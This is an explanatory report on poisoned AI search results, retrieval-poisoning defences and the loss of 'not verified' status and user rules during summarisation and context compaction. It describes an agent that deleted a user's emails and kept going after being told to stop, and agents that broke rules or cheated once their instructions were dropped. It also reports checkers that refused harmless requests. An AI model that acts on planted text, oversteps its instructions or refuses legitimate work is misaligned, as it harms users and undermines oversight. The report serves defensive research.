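In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18, with wire fraud and conspiracy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), Love often posed as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, and Chan posed as his financial adviser. The two allegedly took about $1.3 million for investments that did not exist. Investigators have identified 26 victims, and Love met most of the women through dating apps. CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that Love has pleaded not guilty and that the trial is due to begin on 15 December.

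Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. Because of his own false posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). The prosecutors' press release does not mention AI.

Love allegedly used Google's AI Overview as proof. REVOLT's *The unbelievable lengths Daejon Love allegedly went to convince people* describes an Instagram story, reviewed by the Los Angeles Times, in which he showed an overview that called him a 49ers receiver and told viewers, "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google."

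If the allegations are true, the women searched Google for a second source and got Love's own claim back in different words. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the search added no observation to the claim. Love could do this without hacking anything, by posting about a subject that interested nobody else. News sites don't report that someone has never played professional football, so they were unlikely to contradict him.

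Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the responses tested. Later research attributed this more to data voids than to the volume of planted articles. Einarsson and colleagues also cite a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

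The 49ers' own roster was a better check. Love could not edit it, and it is meant to be complete, so a missing name is strong evidence that someone doesn't play for the team, while failing to find the name in a web search proves very little.

It is unknown how much the AI answers contributed to the alleged fraud. The court document does not give the number of women who saw one, and according to REVOLT, Love also had custom helmets, altered videos and an app that displayed invented bank balances.

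### Curated collections and the open web

The most direct filter is to choose the documents in advance. In a test of the Icelandic service Evrópuvefur, Einarsson and colleagues compared an archive of approved articles with open web search on the same 287 questions. Five reviewers flagged bad sources and also judged the answers.

| Share of reviews in which the answer… | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
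| addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| was publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Among answers that addressed the question: | | |
| was publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| was factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| used relevant sources | 78% | 65% |

The archive failed mostly because it lacked enough material. In 87% of the reviews that marked an archive answer as not addressing the question, the answer contained a statement that the material was insufficient. When the archive did cover a question, its answers were more often fit to publish. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and because the archive tended to cover different questions, the lower half of the table compares somewhat different sets. The reviewers could also see which kind of source each answer used.

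Readers could not have spotted the weak sources from the quality of the writing. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question, stayed on topic and read well about as often as those without one, and any differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Einarsson and colleagues also tested listing trusted websites in the model's instructions and asking it to prefer them. Those sites received 12% of citations without the list and 21% with it. Most citations still went elsewhere because the list was only a request. Software can enforce such a list by discarding every other page before the model sees it, but the researchers did not test this.

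Small technical changes also affected which sources the model cited. In the service's ordinary web mode, it never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the test of the trusted list, with the same model and nearly the same instructions, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without. The two set-ups differed mainly in how the model had to format its citations, and they ran a few days apart. An organisation that audits its sources may therefore have to repeat the audit after an update that seems harmless.

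The experiment did not include an attacker, and the safety of a closed collection depends on the rules about who can write to it. The fake support numbers were on sites that a broad list of universities and government bodies would have allowed. In the supplier example, the false "approved" was in the company's own document store. Einarsson and colleagues also point out that a public body that restricts its sources takes on an uncomfortable amount of editorial power, since whoever maintains the list decides which views citizens can find.

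### Scoring the publisher

Search engines can rank publishers instead of excluding them. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, a paper by researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu and several universities and institutes, give a formula for a conventional authority score:

A(q, d) = g(s)

Here q is the search query, d is a document and s is the category of the website that hosts it, such as government, company or verified individual. The function g assigns each category a fixed level of authority. The query appears only on the left of the equation and doesn't affect the score, so a government health site has as much authority on cruise bookings as on health records. The full ranking also depends on relevance, freshness and presentation, but a page stuffed with the words "Royal Caribbean" can score well on relevance too.

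In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) rate publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish arbitrary text with the publisher's authority. They call this the content-injection barrier and grade it low, medium or high. They collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the US and Japan from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search on.

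Some of the systems cited mostly primary sources, while others relied more on sites where planting text is easy. The difference seems to begin with the search, because systems that cited few primary sources also tended to have few in their search results. Answers about ruling parties relied more on sites where planting text is easy than answers about opposition parties did. Telling the system about the user's politics made little difference.

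These results show where an attacker would have the best chance, but Mochizuki and Noguchi did not plant anything or measure whether an attack would succeed. Their grades also describe a publisher's usual defences. Even if a university's website is normally hard to publish on, someone who has found a security hole in it may be able to publish there.

Other systems score the page itself. Mochizuki and Noguchi describe AuthGR, which rates a page's text, layout, design and density of advertising using a model that can read images. This might have caught the crude file on the government site, but it would be weaker against a well-made imitation. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite a disinformation campaign that created more than 700 fake news sites by copying the designs of real ones. Scoring the publisher can expose an imitation because it has the wrong owner, but can let through spam on a genuine site.

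### Filtering out documents that look alike

Much of the research on planted documents goes back to PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. As Mochizuki and Noguchi explain, it showed that adding a small amount of text to a document collection could make a RAG system give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. For the attack to work, the search must return the planted text and the model must use it. Zou and colleagues targeted questions with one short answer, such as who runs a company, and a question about a customer service number also has a short answer.

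*TrustRAG* (2025), one of the best-known defences, removes retrieved documents that resemble each other too closely. Documents that an attacker produces in the same way for the same question tend to have more similar embeddings than ordinary documents. The software sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and checks whether either group is suspiciously tight. The model then compares the remaining documents with what it learned in training.

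But honest documents on the same subject also resemble each other. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper about an attack that disguises planted documents, found that TrustRAG was the strongest defence it tested against that attack. It also tested TrustRAG with no attack, using NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, so the model had to rely on the retrieved documents. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of them, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

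This is probably close to a worst case, because the model was small and could not draw on prior knowledge. But companies use retrieval for questions that a model can't answer from its training. No model learns a supplier's new account number in training, so TrustRAG's second stage would have nothing to compare it with. The clustering stage also depends on several planted documents resembling each other, so it is unlikely to detect a single hacked page.

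### Why copies do not corroborate each other

Some defences instead reward agreement between documents. Li and Chen (2026) describe two in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and takes the majority answer, while ReliabilityRAG selects a set of documents that don't contradict each other. Both are sensible if the documents have independent authors, but someone who wrote most of the documents could control the result.

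TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that journalists and an analyst found both Google and ChatGPT presenting the same false hotline as the customer service number of several cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. The article explains that an AI system can treat information as credible because it is repeated across websites and forums.

A copied page adds no evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a page is four times as likely to print a given number when the number is right as when it is wrong. If the number starts with even odds of being right, one such page raises the probability to 80%. Three pages whose authors each checked the number separately multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 98%. But if two of the authors copied the third, they would have printed the number whether it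 was right or wrong, and the probability stays at 80%. If a fraudster wrote the original, the probability is far lower than 80%.

Counting different publishers doesn't solve the problem. The University of California, Merced and the fertility clinic are unrelated, but the same fraudsters could have written the text on both sites. Copying isn't a sign of fraud either, because hundreds of travel sites may copy an airline's correct number from the airline. Agreement between sites confirms a number only if each author had a separate way of finding it out, and similarity between texts cannot establish that.

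### Passing trust from one document to another

Li and Chen's method, TrustPropRAG, starts with a limited number of documents that people have marked as reliable or unreliable, then spreads those judgments to related documents through a network of documents. It adds a supporting link between two documents if they come from the same source or if a small language model classifies them as agreeing, and a conflicting link if the model classifies them as contradictory.

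Every document i then receives a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The software chooses the scores that make this total as small as possible:

Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting links + Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over conflicting links + λ Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over marked documents

The weight w is the confidence in a link, yᵢ is the score that a person's mark implies (near 1 for reliable, near 0 for unreliable), and λ sets how much the marks count. The first sum pulls the scores of documents that support each other together. The second pushes the scores of conflicting documents towards a total of 1. The third keeps the score of each marked document near yᵢ.

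Suppose pages A and B give the same phone number, page C gives a different one, and someone has marked A as unreliable, with y = 0.1. The total is smallest when A and B score 0.1 and C scores 0.9, so a single mark determines all three scores. Without it, the total would be just as small with A and B at 0.9 and C at 0.1. The links record only whether pages agree, not which are right, so Li and Chen need people's judgments to start from.

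Li and Chen took 300 questions from each of three standard collections. For half of the questions, they added fluent false documents written with the PoisonedRAG method. They correctly labelled 30% of all documents as true or false, and ranked search results 60% by trust and 40% by relevance. The table shows how often the models' answers contained the correct answer with one of the three search methods tested, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

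| Method | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26% | 39% | 49% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 33% | 41% | 63% |
| Best other competing method | 39% | 48% | 72% |
| TrustPropRAG | 44% | 59% | 77% |

The share of true documents among the five the model received rose from about half to between 88% and 96%. On MS MARCO, marking 10% of the documents was enough to get most of the benefit, and the method still helped when 40% of the marks were wrong.

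Part of the advantage comes from the marks, which the competing methods do not use, but spreading the marks through the network also improves accuracy. In a separate comparison on MS MARCO and Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 31% without a defence and 36% when the software used the marks but did not spread them. It was 44% when the marks spread only through agreement and contradiction between texts, and 49% when they also spread through shared sources.

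The last step, from 44% to 49%, is the least likely to carry over to the web. MS MARCO and Natural Questions do not record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented the sources and never gave a true and a false document the same source. Marking one false document could therefore lower the scores of its false neighbours without harming a true one. The Rutgers site held both genuine pages and planted files. A supporting link between them would pull their scores together, which could make the planted files more trusted or the genuine pages less trusted.

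Another problem is that the rule for conflicting links assumes that when two documents disagree, one of them is right. But an airline may have one correct number and dozens of false ones in circulation. If someone marks one false number as unreliable, and the only linked page gives another false number, the linked page's score rises to 0.9.

The marks could also be systematically wrong, which is worse than random error. Li and Chen suggest using signals such as thumbs-up ratings, but a traveller who called a false number and got through at once might well give it a thumbs-up before discovering a fraudulent charge on their card statement.

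Li and Chen also put each document's trust score in the prompt and told the model to rely more on documents with high scores. In a test on MS MARCO with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised accuracy from 41% to 46% when the scores came from the network. The same kind of prompt without those calculated scores did not help (27%, compared with 28% for no defence). As with the "unchecked" label in Bronder's experiment, a score can help a model choose between documents only if good and bad documents get different scores.

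### Can this page support this particular answer?

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing the general authority score with three tests of the information that a document would contribute:

- whether the source has the authority, expertise or first-hand access that this information requires;
- whether the information still applies at the time the question is about;
- whether traceable evidence supports the factual claims.

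The first test handles both documented cases. A government health technology office has no first-hand knowledge of Royal Caribbean's phone lines, so its page can't support the answer, whether or not someone has hacked it. Love's posts are good evidence of what he told people, but not of who plays for the 49ers, because the team decides that. The test about time matters for official sources too, since the number on Hannon's tickets came from the proper source but no longer worked.

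Zhong and colleagues report that upgrades based on the framework improved both the retrieved material and the final answers in Baidu's live system. Their human reviewers judged which answer better met the user's need, so those judgments don't measure resistance to deliberate fraud.

The test of first-hand access works only if the software knows who the source really is. A supplier is the best authority on its own bank account, so an email in the supplier's name would pass if the software trusted the name without checking it. A cloned airline website would pass for the same reason. The test would do better against the model's summary of the ticket, because the first-hand record of an approval is in the ticket database, where the software should look for it.

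### When is no answer better than a doubtful one?

The right balance between coverage and trust depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether an authoritative source exists. For someone curious about the history of Iceland's relations with the EU, an archive that fails on half the questions is a poor substitute for the web, and a weak source does limited harm. Wrong phone numbers or bank details, however, can cost thousands of dollars, and the organisation concerned knows the correct ones. A search service could reasonably refuse to show a support number unless it came from the company's own website, and a payment system needs even stricter limits on what outside text may authorise.

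A strict rule of this kind would have kept the false Swiss numbers out of AI Mode if the software had identified the real Swiss website. It would not have solved Hannon's problem, because she had already tried the airline's own channels. If Google had sent her back to them, she would have rejoined the queue behind 47 people.

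## What happens to the words "not verified" when text is summarised or stored?

The words "not verified" often disappear, and even when they remain, a checker may approve the request anyway. Both problems can occur without an attacker. In the supplier example, a model doing an ordinary job changed "pending verification" to "details updated and approved". Hu measured how often ordinary summaries and memory notes lose a claim's status, and how much more often a checker approves something risky when they do.

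### One request with four different notes

Hu wrote 40 risky workplace requests, such as approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Each would be acceptable if someone had verified the authorisation, but otherwise a checker should refuse it or refer it to a person. Another 16 requests were harmless, such as adding a new colleague to the team calendar. Hu asked eleven language models whether each action was safe and authorised, and varied only what the accompanying note claimed about authorisation. The table shows how often three of the models approved the risky requests, where 1 means always.

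| Condition | Claim in the note | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | None | 0.751 | 0.243 | 0.770 |
| Tag visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.480 |
| Tag lost | "this action is authorized" | 0.975 | 0.601 | 0.995 |
| Verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" | 0.978 | 0.609 | 1.000 |

For Qwen and Llama, the figures are the average probability the model gave to approving rather than refusing. For GPT-4o-mini, Hu counted approvals in five sampled answers per request.

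The status-loss effect is approval with the tag lost minus approval with the tag visible:

Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible

For Qwen2.5-14B, approval rose from 8.9% to 97.5%, an increase of 88.6 percentage points, when the note no longer marked the claim as unverified.

In the "no claim" row, where nobody had mentioned authorisation, Qwen2.5-14B approved risky requests at a rate of 0.751. About three-quarters of the 0.886 therefore comes from the tag holding approval below that level, and only 0.224 from the bare claim raising it. Without a claim, Llama approved risky requests less often than Qwen did, and for Llama the claim accounts for most of the effect (0.358 of 0.549).

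Once the "not verified" tag was gone, the checkers treated a claim with no stated status almost the same as one marked "VERIFIED". In all nine models with downloadable weights, approval in these two conditions differed by less than 0.06.

Some checkers also ignored the tag when it was present. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4.0% of risky requests without a claim, but 99.4% with a claim marked "UNVERIFIED". Mistral-7B approved every request with a tagged claim. Preserving the tag would not help a system that uses a checker like these.

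The "tag lost" note also omits the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so Hu tested different wordings to see which part mattered. Describing the claim only as "requester-reported" lowered Llama's approval from 0.60 to 0.19, but Qwen2.5-14B's only from 0.98 to 0.87. Naming the source of a claim is therefore an unreliable substitute for stating that nobody has verified it. An explicit warning brought approval to zero in all three models Hu tested with it.

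Hu added similar notes to two existing safety benchmarks to check that the effect did not depend on the hand-written requests. In these notes, a supervisor reported that the action was authorised, and the attribution to the supervisor remained even when the tag was lost. The table gives average approval across nine models.

| Benchmark | No claim | Tag visible | Tag lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
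| WildGuard, 754 harmful prompts | 0.156 | 0.225 | 0.298 | 0.365 |
| ATBench, 250 unsafe uses of tools | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.735 | 0.764 |

The claim raised approval even with the tag visible. On both benchmarks, the tag cancelled only about half of the claim's effect.

### How often does the status disappear?

Hu next had models rewrite tagged claims during routine work. Five models wrote 12 summaries each, and five wrote 50 short memory notes each. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then classified each text without knowing which model had written it. They counted the unverified status as lost if the text presented the authorisation as a fact, and as weakened if it kept only an attribution or a mild suggestion to confirm. One output that lost it was "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

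The summarisers lost the "not verified" status in 10–13% of their outputs, or 17% counting outputs that only weakened it. Most losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost the status in five to seven of its 12 summaries. Three of the other four models never lost it. This suggests that a reasonably capable summariser usually preserves the status, although 12 summaries per model is a small sample.

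Memory notes were much worse.

| Model writing the memory note | Status lost | Status lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost the "not verified" status in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its memory notes, so the loss depends heavily on the kind of text the model has to write. The memory notes probably lost it more often because they had to be shorter, but Hu did not test length separately.

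These losses are also easy to mismeasure. A search for the literal tag would have counted 60% of Mistral's memory notes as having lost the status, but the two stronger models agreed on an outright loss in only 36%. Most of the difference came from notes that weakened the status without losing it completely. When Hu tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge of the 60 summaries, it classified 75% as having lost the status, about six times as many as the two stronger models did.

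### The full pipeline

Hu then connected the parts. One model proposed an action with a tagged claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary into a memory note, and a separate checker read only that note.

| Checker | Approval of risky requests: tag visible → after the pipeline | Refusal of harmless requests: tag visible → after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
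| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

After the pipeline, approval of risky requests rose to between 57% and 81%, and all three checkers approved every harmless request. But the right-hand column shows that the tag had been a crude safeguard. With the tag visible, Qwen2.5-14B refused every request, including harmless ones such as calendar invitations, so it had not been telling safe actions from unsafe ones. A company would soon stop using a checker that did this.

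The pipeline removed the literal tag from only 41% of the final notes, so its removal cannot explain the whole increase. The summariser, the memory model or both had also changed each request's length, wording and tone.

### Why a more faithful summariser did not cure it

Hu had chosen the summariser in the pipeline because it had the worst record. Replacing it with Llama-3.1-8B increased the share of notes that kept wording about the status from 59% to 98%. Yet approval of risky requests fell only from 58% to 48% with one checker and from 53% to 43% with the other, and both falls could be due to chance. With the original tag, approval had been at most 4%.

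Hu attributes this to the rewritten notes keeping the words but putting them in the wrong place. The notes often made the authorisation the main statement and moved the doubt to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The second sentence is accurate, but it no longer contradicts the first. A reader could think that the paperwork is missing, rather than that nobody has established whether the action is allowed. Hu's explanation is plausible, but Hu supports it with sample notes and did not count how many had this form.

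A direct instruction to the summariser worked better in a simpler test without the memory step. When Hu asked for a summary that preserved where the claim came from, the status-loss effect almost disappeared for Llama and Mistral but only shrank for the Qwen models.

### Why adding the tag back helped only partly

If the pipeline loses the tag, the software could add it back before the checker reads the note. Hu tried this on the 15 risky requests whose status had disappeared, adding "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" at the end of each note. Approval fell from 0.85 to 0.69 for Llama, from 0.73 to 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.68 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-14B. Approval of the same requests had been 0.08 or lower with the original tagged note.

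One reason is that 11 of the 15 notes omitted both the claim of authorisation and its status. A note might contain only an instruction to issue a refund, for example, so a tag at the end would have no claim to qualify. Judging from the averages, the checkers still approved these 11 requests at rates of roughly 0.55 to 0.8. Part of the pipeline's effect therefore comes from checkers approving instructions that give no sign authorisation was ever in doubt. This is not status laundering in the strict sense, because no claim survived for the checkers to overrate.

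For the other four notes, Hu compared placing the tag at the end with placing it beside the claim. Approval was lower for all three checkers when the tag was beside the claim. The difference was large for Qwen2.5-7B (0.57 beside the claim, 0.99 at the end) but small for Llama (0.58 and 0.63). Four notes are too few to establish how much placement matters.

Writing the status as a labelled field instead of a sentence did not reliably preserve it either. In a test with 40 requests, Llama-3.1-8B kept the status attached to the claim in every summary when the original was ordinary prose, but in only 10% when it was a field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, keeping 85–88% of the statuses, compared with about 20–25% in prose. A model can drop the field like any other words if it is part of the text being rewritten. Hu concludes that systems should carry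 the status separately, attached to the specific claim, but did not build such a system.

### Why telling the checker to be suspicious led it to refuse legitimate requests

Hu also changed the checker's instructions while keeping the notes the same. Under the new rule, the checker had to treat an action as authorised only if someone had explicitly verified the authorisation, and otherwise refuse or escalate. Results varied widely among the six models given this rule.

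The status-loss effect disappeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many harmless requests that the rule gave it no reason to refuse, since their notes contained the word "VERIFIED".

The instruction probably made Llama more cautious about everything, without making it better at distinguishing verified from unverified claims. The tag alone had a similar effect in the first experiment, where it lowered Llama's approval of harmless requests from 0.70 to 0.40. Hu did not investigate what happened inside the model, so this explanation is a guess.

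Even a checker that followed the rule perfectly would have to refuse or escalate routine requests, such as adding a colleague to a calendar, because nobody formally verifies permission for them. A workable rule would first have to specify which actions need authorisation. It would also depend on who can write "VERIFIED", since a summariser can add that word as easily as it can remove "UNVERIFIED".

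### How far do Hu's results extend?

The experiments show clearly that losing the status can change a checker's decision, because the first experiment kept the request and the claim the same. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in working systems. One researcher wrote all 56 requests and decided which were risky, and some of those decisions are debatable, such as classing a one-month subscription extension for an unhappy customer as risky.

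The choice of models is the larger limitation. Nine of the eleven checkers in the main test had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their results are a poor guide to how often Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would approve the same requests. Bronder's small experiment on Opus 5 gives some reason for concern, since adding an "unchecked" label and other fields did not clearly stop the model from using a false record.

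### A guess that became "Answer Identified"

The first half of the problem, the rewriting, has more evidence from current models. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent frontier models as summarisers of an agent's history. The researchers began with 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through and had a model shrink the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had needed from that point.

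On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's summaries were the most useful: the agent completed 68.5% of the tasks with them and 59.5% with GPT-5.6-Sol's. The step limit may explain part of the fall, because a second attempt can take longer by chance.

Chen and colleagues looked for an error they call premature commitment, in which the history leaves a hypothesis open but the summary presents it as settled without new evidence. This is close to what happened to the supplier's bank details. The error occurred in 46% of the failures where the agent ran out of steps and in 57% of the others, where it stopped early. The researchers did not report how often the error occurred in successful runs, so these figures do not show that it caused the failures. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the errors, and people checked a subset.

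One task shows how the error develops. The agent had to find a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school, and then identify the girls' school. Its last search before compaction found Emmanuel College in Australia, which opened in 1991 after such a merger, but Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found the right school.

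GLM 5.3 Flash summarised the same history under the heading "Answer Identified" and described the name as "Latin-derived". The agent accepted this and submitted the wrong girls' school two steps later. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol recorded that the name was Hebrew. With their summaries, the agent rejected Emmanuel College, searched for about 20 more steps and then chose another school that did not fit the description. Only the summaries by Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash led to the right answer, and with Opus 5's the agent did so by finding a web page that reproduced the puzzle. Recording a doubt prevented the quickest wrong answer here, but it was not enough to produce a correct one.

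The agent had guessed early on that the school was in a gold-rush town and had used those words in its searches. The puzzle did not mention a gold rush, but all twelve summaries presented it as one of the clues. After compaction, the agent could no longer tell its own guess from the clues in the user's question.

### Lost facts

Compaction also removes ordinary facts, but these losses can be easier to notice. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude condense 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When they asked about specific facts afterwards, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and replied to the other 60% that it did not have the information.

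The 40% is hard to interpret as a share of all 2,000 facts, since that would leave fewer than four characters of summary for each fact retained. The replies are more informative than the percentage. A question about a missing drug measurement exposes the gap, and the model's reply can acknowledge it. But when the word "unverified" is missing, the sentence still looks complete, so the checker has no reason to ask whether the claim was verified.

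Compaction can drop rules too. Zahn and Chana also placed 20 project rules in a long simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, and compacted the conversation repeatedly. The model retained 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. It kept working with no sign that anything was missing, presumably because it could always fall back on the usual way of doing things. Zahn and Chana propose their own memory system as an alternative, so they had an interest in showing that compaction fails.

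### Lost instructions and a deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until instructed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that during the compaction "it lost my original instruction".

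The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is based on a single news report of Yue's account, so the stated cause is Yue's own diagnosis. That diagnosis would also explain only part of what happened, because Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop after the deletions had started, and it continued until Yue reached the computer it was running on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the basic situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing, and in 2 of the 25 where it remained.

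When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent given that summary has a task that conflicts with the user's rule against acting, and it may follow the task instead of the rule.

### Which rules disappear first?

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 standing instructions in longer chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. The models were mostly small or open, and the test was hard because each instruction appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, and each chat history combined more than 100 separate conversations. In one set of histories with only 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90%.

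The average loss is less alarming in real coding sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions between users and coding agents and found that the next summary preserved 81% of the users' 269 requirements. But summaries dropped 36% of the requirements about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build.

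Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without a rule against touching certain files. The same reasoning applies to the words "not verified". A payment agent needs the account number to make a transfer, but it can make the transfer without knowing that nobody has checked the number.

The same pattern appeared in experiments where agents had to rebuild existing software under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. The summary prompt specifically asked the model to keep such constraints, but Claude Opus 4.6 still dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth, because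 each summary was based on the one before. The later average may partly reflect which models summarised most often.

The loss of the rules had little visible effect on task scores. More frequent compaction did not measurably lower performance for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their work from files. The rules, however, were only in the context. Some agents broke them, but they began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

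### Does a better agent make up for a bad summary?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the model that writes the summary from the one that acts on it. In each scenario, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the rule in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one deliberately severe compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. In a check of 81 compacted sessions, agents never broke the rule in the 18 where it had survived, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

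On five company-specific rules, Chen then tried every combination of three models as summariser and agent.

| Model that wrote the summary | Violations with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent | With GLM-5.1 | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summary, but it broke one about half the time when either of the other models wrote the summary. The choice of summariser therefore mattered more than the choice of agent, although each figure comes from only 15 trials. A company that tests its payment agent thoroughly but uses a cheaper model for summaries could be testing the wrong component.

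Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Training already discourages models from breaking those norms, so following them doesn't depend on the summary including them. But a model can't learn from training that a particular supplier's new account number is still unchecked.

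Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping rules separate from the summary. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any standing instruction into a list, which the software attached to every compacted history. The list contained 90–95% of the instructions, and in multiple-choice tests the models chose the answer that complied with them 93–96% of the time. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a warning that nobody has verified a supplier's bank details if that warning came from a ticket or another agent.

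## How can verified status be kept apart from generated text?

The platform, meaning the ordinary software that runs the model, its tools and its storage, can keep the verified status in a field that no model can write to. Before a payment goes out, a program checks that field and ignores any status given in the text. In the supplier example, the ticket still had the correct status, "pending verification", but no program checked the transfer against it.

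Hu recommends that checkers read a separate status field directly instead of relying on a warning in the text. The field helps only if the platform fills it from something it observed, such as the channel a message came through or a click by a logged-in employee, and the model has no tool that can change it. Ordinary code also has to check the field, because a field pasted into a prompt becomes text again.

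Typed fields also help during compaction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that coding agents that kept message roles as typed fields never misattributed outside text to the user, while agents that turned the roles into plain text did so in 87–100% of tests.

### The memory firewall

Xu and colleagues built a system of this kind for agent memory in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. A model still writes the text of each note, but the platform stores the note in a record with six fields:

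- the content, which is the text itself;
- the source of the information;
- a trust level;
- the transformation history, meaning the steps that turned the original into the note;
- risk labels, for the consequences of actions connected with the note;
- a flag that marks notes derived from outside material.

The model controls only the first field. If it writes "user-confirmed" in the text, the trust level stays the same.

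The six trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. "Trusted tool" means only that the platform has authenticated the tool, so a web page the tool fetches is still external.

The central rule, which Xu and colleagues call non-amplification, is that a claim gets no more authority than its least trusted support:

authority(q) ≤ min { authority(oᵢ) : oᵢ supports q }

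Summarising the observations that support a claim in a note can preserve information, but it cannot raise the claim's standing. Only a recorded event, such as a user's confirmation, can do that, and the event must cover the same user, target, type of action and scope.

When the agent proposes an action, a gate compares the authority of the supporting notes with the risk of the action.

| Type of action | Example | Minimum trust level |
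|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching or opening a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending an email or deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Making a payment or booking | User-confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

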